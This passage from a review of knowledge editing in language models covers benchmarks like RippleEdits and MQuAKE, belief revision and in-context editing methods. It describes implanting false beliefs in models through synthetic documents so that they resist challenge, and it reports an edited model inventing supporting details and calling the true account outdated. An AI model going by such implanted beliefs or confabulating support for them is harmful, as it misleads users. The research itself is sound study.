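Both kinds of compositionality involve chained questions. In the first kind, the edited fact is the first step, as in the Mathews question. In the second, it is a later step, as in the question about the capital of Picasso's country.

The first four categories call for a new answer, but more strictly in some cases than in others. Prince Roger Nelson is Prince, so the alias question tests the edited fact under another name. Siblinghood is symmetric, so Carminowe must have Prince as a sibling. Most relations can't be reversed this way. If Mathews is British, a model asked to name a British citizen need not name him, because there are many millions of others. A chained answer follows only if the other fact in the chain is unchanged.

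It can be hard to say what should change after an edit, such as one that makes Carminowe Prince's sibling. When Cohen and colleagues present the categories, they expect Prince's mother to stay the same. But when they describe how they wrote the tests, they give a rule that siblings share a mother, so Carminowe's mother would also become Prince's. Either result is consistent with the edit, since the two could share both parents or only a father.

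The researchers wrote such rules by hand for 54 relations. They then checked 200 of the resulting questions and found that the answer was always of the right type, such as a person for a question about a sibling. This check did not cover whether the answer had to follow from the edit.

The original results are now mostly of historical interest because the models were small or old. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-2 XL with three editors. One of them, MEND, trains a second network to compute the weight change, as PropMEND does. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

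| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% with every model and method. The last column is the most worrying, because the model lost more than 60% of the facts that should have stayed the same. In samples of ROME's failures on three models, the models gave the old answer only 21% to 27% of the time. In the rest, they gave another wrong answer or wrote something like "unknown". A low score on RippleEdits can therefore mean that an edit spread too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

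*ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest of the six categories. Part of the difficulty may come from which answers the benchmark accepts. Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. GPT-3 then averaged between 78% and 90% on the three parts of the benchmark, but it declined to answer 49 of 100 sampled questions about logical consequences. The benchmark counts declining as failure, although "unknown" may be the most sensible reply to a question about the mother of somebody's newly invented sibling.

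### Several ways for Mathews to be British

The Mathews edit leaves just as much open. At least three stories would make him British.

| What happened | Birthplace | Ever an American citizen? | Capital of his country |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in Britain and was only ever British | Changes | No | London |
| He was born in the United States and gave up his citizenship for a British one | Stays | Yes | London |
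| He was born in the United States and added a British citizenship | Stays | Yes, and he remained one | London or Washington D.C. |

The third story is consistent with the sentence that an editor typically trains on, "Eddie Mathews is a citizen of the United Kingdom", but not with the usual notation for edits, which replaces one country with the other.

"London" is a correct answer in all three stories, so the chained question is a fairly safe test. Mathews's birthplace is a bad test, because a benchmark that required a British birthplace would penalise a model for settling on naturalisation, and one that required an American birthplace would penalise a model for deciding he was born in Britain. Some questions don't make sense in every story. "When did Mathews give up his American citizenship?" has an answer in the second story but rests on a false assumption in the other two.

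Properties inside the model, such as the gradient similarity that Qin and colleagues measured or closeness in the model's geometry, may predict which facts will change together, but an editor can't use them to determine which facts should change together.

### No agreed standard for revising beliefs

Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of belief revision. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that knowledge editing faces the same problem, and they list twelve open problems.

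It is often unclear which consequences of an edit should follow, because new information can fit many possible worlds. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots does not learn whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the possible world most similar to the actual one, but people can disagree about which world that is. Edits also lack context. A person told that the Space Needle is in London could ask who said so and on what evidence, but an editing method gets only the sentence. What a reasoner should conclude from new evidence also depends on its prior beliefs, so two models could respond differently to the same edit and both be right.

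Many consequences are also only probable. A person's birthplace makes one citizenship more likely than another without guaranteeing it. To get definite right answers for such cases, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from 100,000 Wikidata facts and decided in advance which relations depended on which. Place of birth influenced citizenship, for example, and place of education influenced occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world and gave the same sentences to a Bayesian model, which calculates how probable each fact should be given the evidence. For citizenship, its rule is:

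P(citizenship | person) = Σ P(citizenship | birthplace) × P(birthplace | person)

The sum runs over all possible birthplaces. The Bayesian model estimates both factors by counting sentences, and treats an edit as a large batch of new sentences, up to 1,000 in the simplest version. If an edit changes someone's birthplace to London, the second factor shifts towards London and British citizenship becomes more probable.

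Hase and colleagues then edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with a small LoRA update. It reproduced the edited facts every time, but when an edit changed the Bayesian model's answer to a dependent question, the transformer gave the new answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a different university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learned the new university but did not update her occupation.

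This is a clear failure by an explicit standard, but the test covered only one editing method on a very small model, and the researchers expect that a larger one might do better. The standard also depends on the choice to let a change of birthplace affect citizenship but not the reverse. If it were applied to Mathews, the Bayesian model would make him British and keep his American birthplace. Someone who also reasoned from effect to likely cause would become less sure that he was born in the United States. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible.

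### Describing the changed world in full

An editor can avoid some of this uncertainty by describing to the model a world in which the new fact is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, began each edit with a description of this kind, several paragraphs long. One of their false facts is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For that fact, an editor can specify in the description whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

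They compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 such facts. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, with each claim in the description entered as a separate one-sentence edit. The third was synthetic document finetuning. For each fact, a language model writes 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens), such as news articles and textbook passages, set in the changed world. The edited model then trains on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. LEGIBLE, by comparison, trains on seven wordings of each new fact.

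Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply the model held each fact. They checked whether it used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states for the fact resembled those for true statements. A related task for a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be to estimate a bakery's oven maintenance budget.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the new facts in such tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The prompted model often gave up the fact when it was told to question what it had learned or when another model argued with it. The model trained on documents usually kept the fact, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

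The documents might work partly because they supply the neighbouring links that a single-fact edit leaves out. AlphaEdit received the same neighbouring claims and still did badly, even with many rewordings of each, which suggests that other factors matter too. This comparison is not entirely fair, because AlphaEdit needs a short subject and object, and claims such as "the amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin" do not fit that form well.

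The second result is more informative. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how different they were from one another. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the description. A model trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but did much worse when it had to apply the fact elsewhere, even though the paraphrases also contained the neighbouring claims. The benefit of varied documents seems to come at least partly from training on the fact in many contexts. This resembles the large effect of practice questions in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

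Slocum and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which varied documents repeat the central fact but leave out the neighbouring claims, so they cannot say whether those claims are necessary. The descriptions also spell out some implications of each fact, so a model may have read about some of the consequences in its training documents instead of inferring them.

A newer experiment suggests that a model can infer many of the neighbouring facts itself. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each time stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new fact there that none of the training documents covered. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B used the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of answers before this training and 86% after training on 10,000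 facts. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the specific fact, unless the fact concerned events after its original training. However, it was easier to talk out of its new beliefs than those models were.

This model's output also included invented supporting details and a claim that the true account was outdated. The model had no description to draw on, so the choice among the possible worlds was left to it. For Mathews, it might have generated a childhood in Leeds or a naturalisation ceremony, either of which would be consistent with the edit. An editor who wants a particular one still has to specify it.

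Sutradhar and Roger also found that training a separate model for each fact made the models worse at telling real things from fictional ones. The single shared model largely kept this ability.

### Keeping the edit outside the weights

Other editing methods leave the old fact in the weights and override it while the model is answering. Zhong and colleagues proposed one of the first, MeLLo, together with MQuAKE. MeLLo stores all the edits as text in a separate memory and prompts the model to split a chained question into smaller ones. For the Mathews question, the model first generates a question about his country of citizenship and answers "the United States" from its weights. It then checks this answer against the stored edits and, because one contradicts it, changes the answer to "the United Kingdom". The next question is about the capital of the United Kingdom, which the model only has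 to recall.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe Reason-KE in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*. They put the edited facts in the prompt, sometimes among irrelevant ones, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to restate the facts, judge which are relevant, apply those and reason to an answer, all in one response. The training changes the weights to teach this procedure, while the new facts stay in the prompt. *Reason-KE++* (2025), by the same researchers, adds reinforcement learning that also rewards correct intermediate steps.

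The table shows accuracy on 3,000 MQuAKE questions without irrelevant facts. MeLLo used a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, because it worked poorly with Qwen.

| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 12.0 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| MeLLo | 80.9 | 40.3 | 9.3 |
| Reason-KE | 97.0 | 88.9 | 95.6 |
| Reason-KE++ | 98.9 | 97.6 | 98.8 |

These scores are far above those of any method that writes single facts into the weights, but the task is easier. In 1,852 of the 3,000 items, the final answer is the object of one of the edits in the prompt, so a model can sometimes copy it. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to give only the answer, with no written steps, it got 92% right. Its accuracy fell to 38% when they added as many as two irrelevant facts for each relevant one in the chain, whereas the full Reason-KE stayed at 88%. Much of the benefit of the written steps therefore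 seems to come from helping the model pick out the right facts.

*EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, addresses the wider set of consequences directly. For each edit, it takes the surrounding facts from Wikidata, adds related ones that the model recalls, and has a language model write a rule for updating them. A planner then splits the question into steps and answers them using the updated facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, EchoEdit scored 68.6% on a revised version of MQuAKE, against 7.4% for AlphaEdit. On two parts of RippleEdits, it scored 53% to 54%, against 8% to 9% for AlphaEdit. When EchoEdit did not collect the surrounding facts, its MQuAKE score fell to 32.8%.

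The problem of deciding what should follow from an edit also applies to EchoEdit. Its worked example starts from the false premise that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and is a Kenyan citizen. An edit moves his birthplace to Hawaii, and the generated rule then makes him an American citizen as well. But birthplace does not determine citizenship everywhere, and a person can change citizenship later, so the rule turns a probable consequence into a required one. An editor can at least read the rule and object to it, which is much harder with a change to the weights.

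### What written answers reveal about the weights

Success with these methods is weak evidence about whether a model links facts internally. MeLLo never changes the weights, so any direct association between Mathews and Washington D.C. is still there. MeLLo passes the new country from one step to the next as text. Any model that can answer the single questions and follow what it has written could do this, whether it normally works hop by hop, recalls answers directly, joins separate facts through a shared representation or stores them in one geometry.

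The written steps are not a reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. When Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, the model got 94.7% of them right, but only 19% of its responses had the right number of steps and only 16% of its intermediate answers were correct. These low figures were partly due to responses in the wrong format, about a quarter of the total. Rewarding the steps as well raised the share of correct intermediate answers to 87%, but raised final accuracy by less than one percentage point.

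Wu and colleagues also describe a failure of Reason-KE. An edit made NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asked where the manufacturer has its headquarters. The model answered "Houston" instead of "Washington D.C." It had applied the edit but got wrong a fact about NASA that nobody had edited, though Wu and colleagues present the error as old knowledge overriding the new facts. Writing out a chain does not help if the model gets one of the links wrong.

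### What the editor gives up

The main drawback of this route is that the edit works only when the model has the stored facts. Anyone who runs the model without them is told again that Mathews is American. The same happens when the model has to answer at once, without looking anything up. Private or dangerous information that an edit was meant to remove is still in the model. Every question also takes extra text or processing, even if it has nothing to do with an edit.

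A fact in the prompt may also be easier to dislodge. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, prompted models often abandoned a false fact when challenged. Those models had not been trained with Reason-KE, which might make a model less likely to abandon the fact, but accuracy on MQuAKE does not measure this.

With thousands of edits, the system must also find the right one for each question. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, criticise locate-then-edit methods as rote memorisation and train a model to reason in writing about edits that a search tool retrieves. The tool looks for the stored edit most similar to the question, so for a question about Mathews, his name should be enough to find the right edit. But a question about the capital of Picasso's country does not mention Spain, so the search may miss the edit that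 moved Spain's capital to Hartford. An early ROME edit misses such questions for much the same reason. MeLLo checks its memory again after each step, so it can find the edit once the model has written "Spain", but only if the model has split the question correctly.
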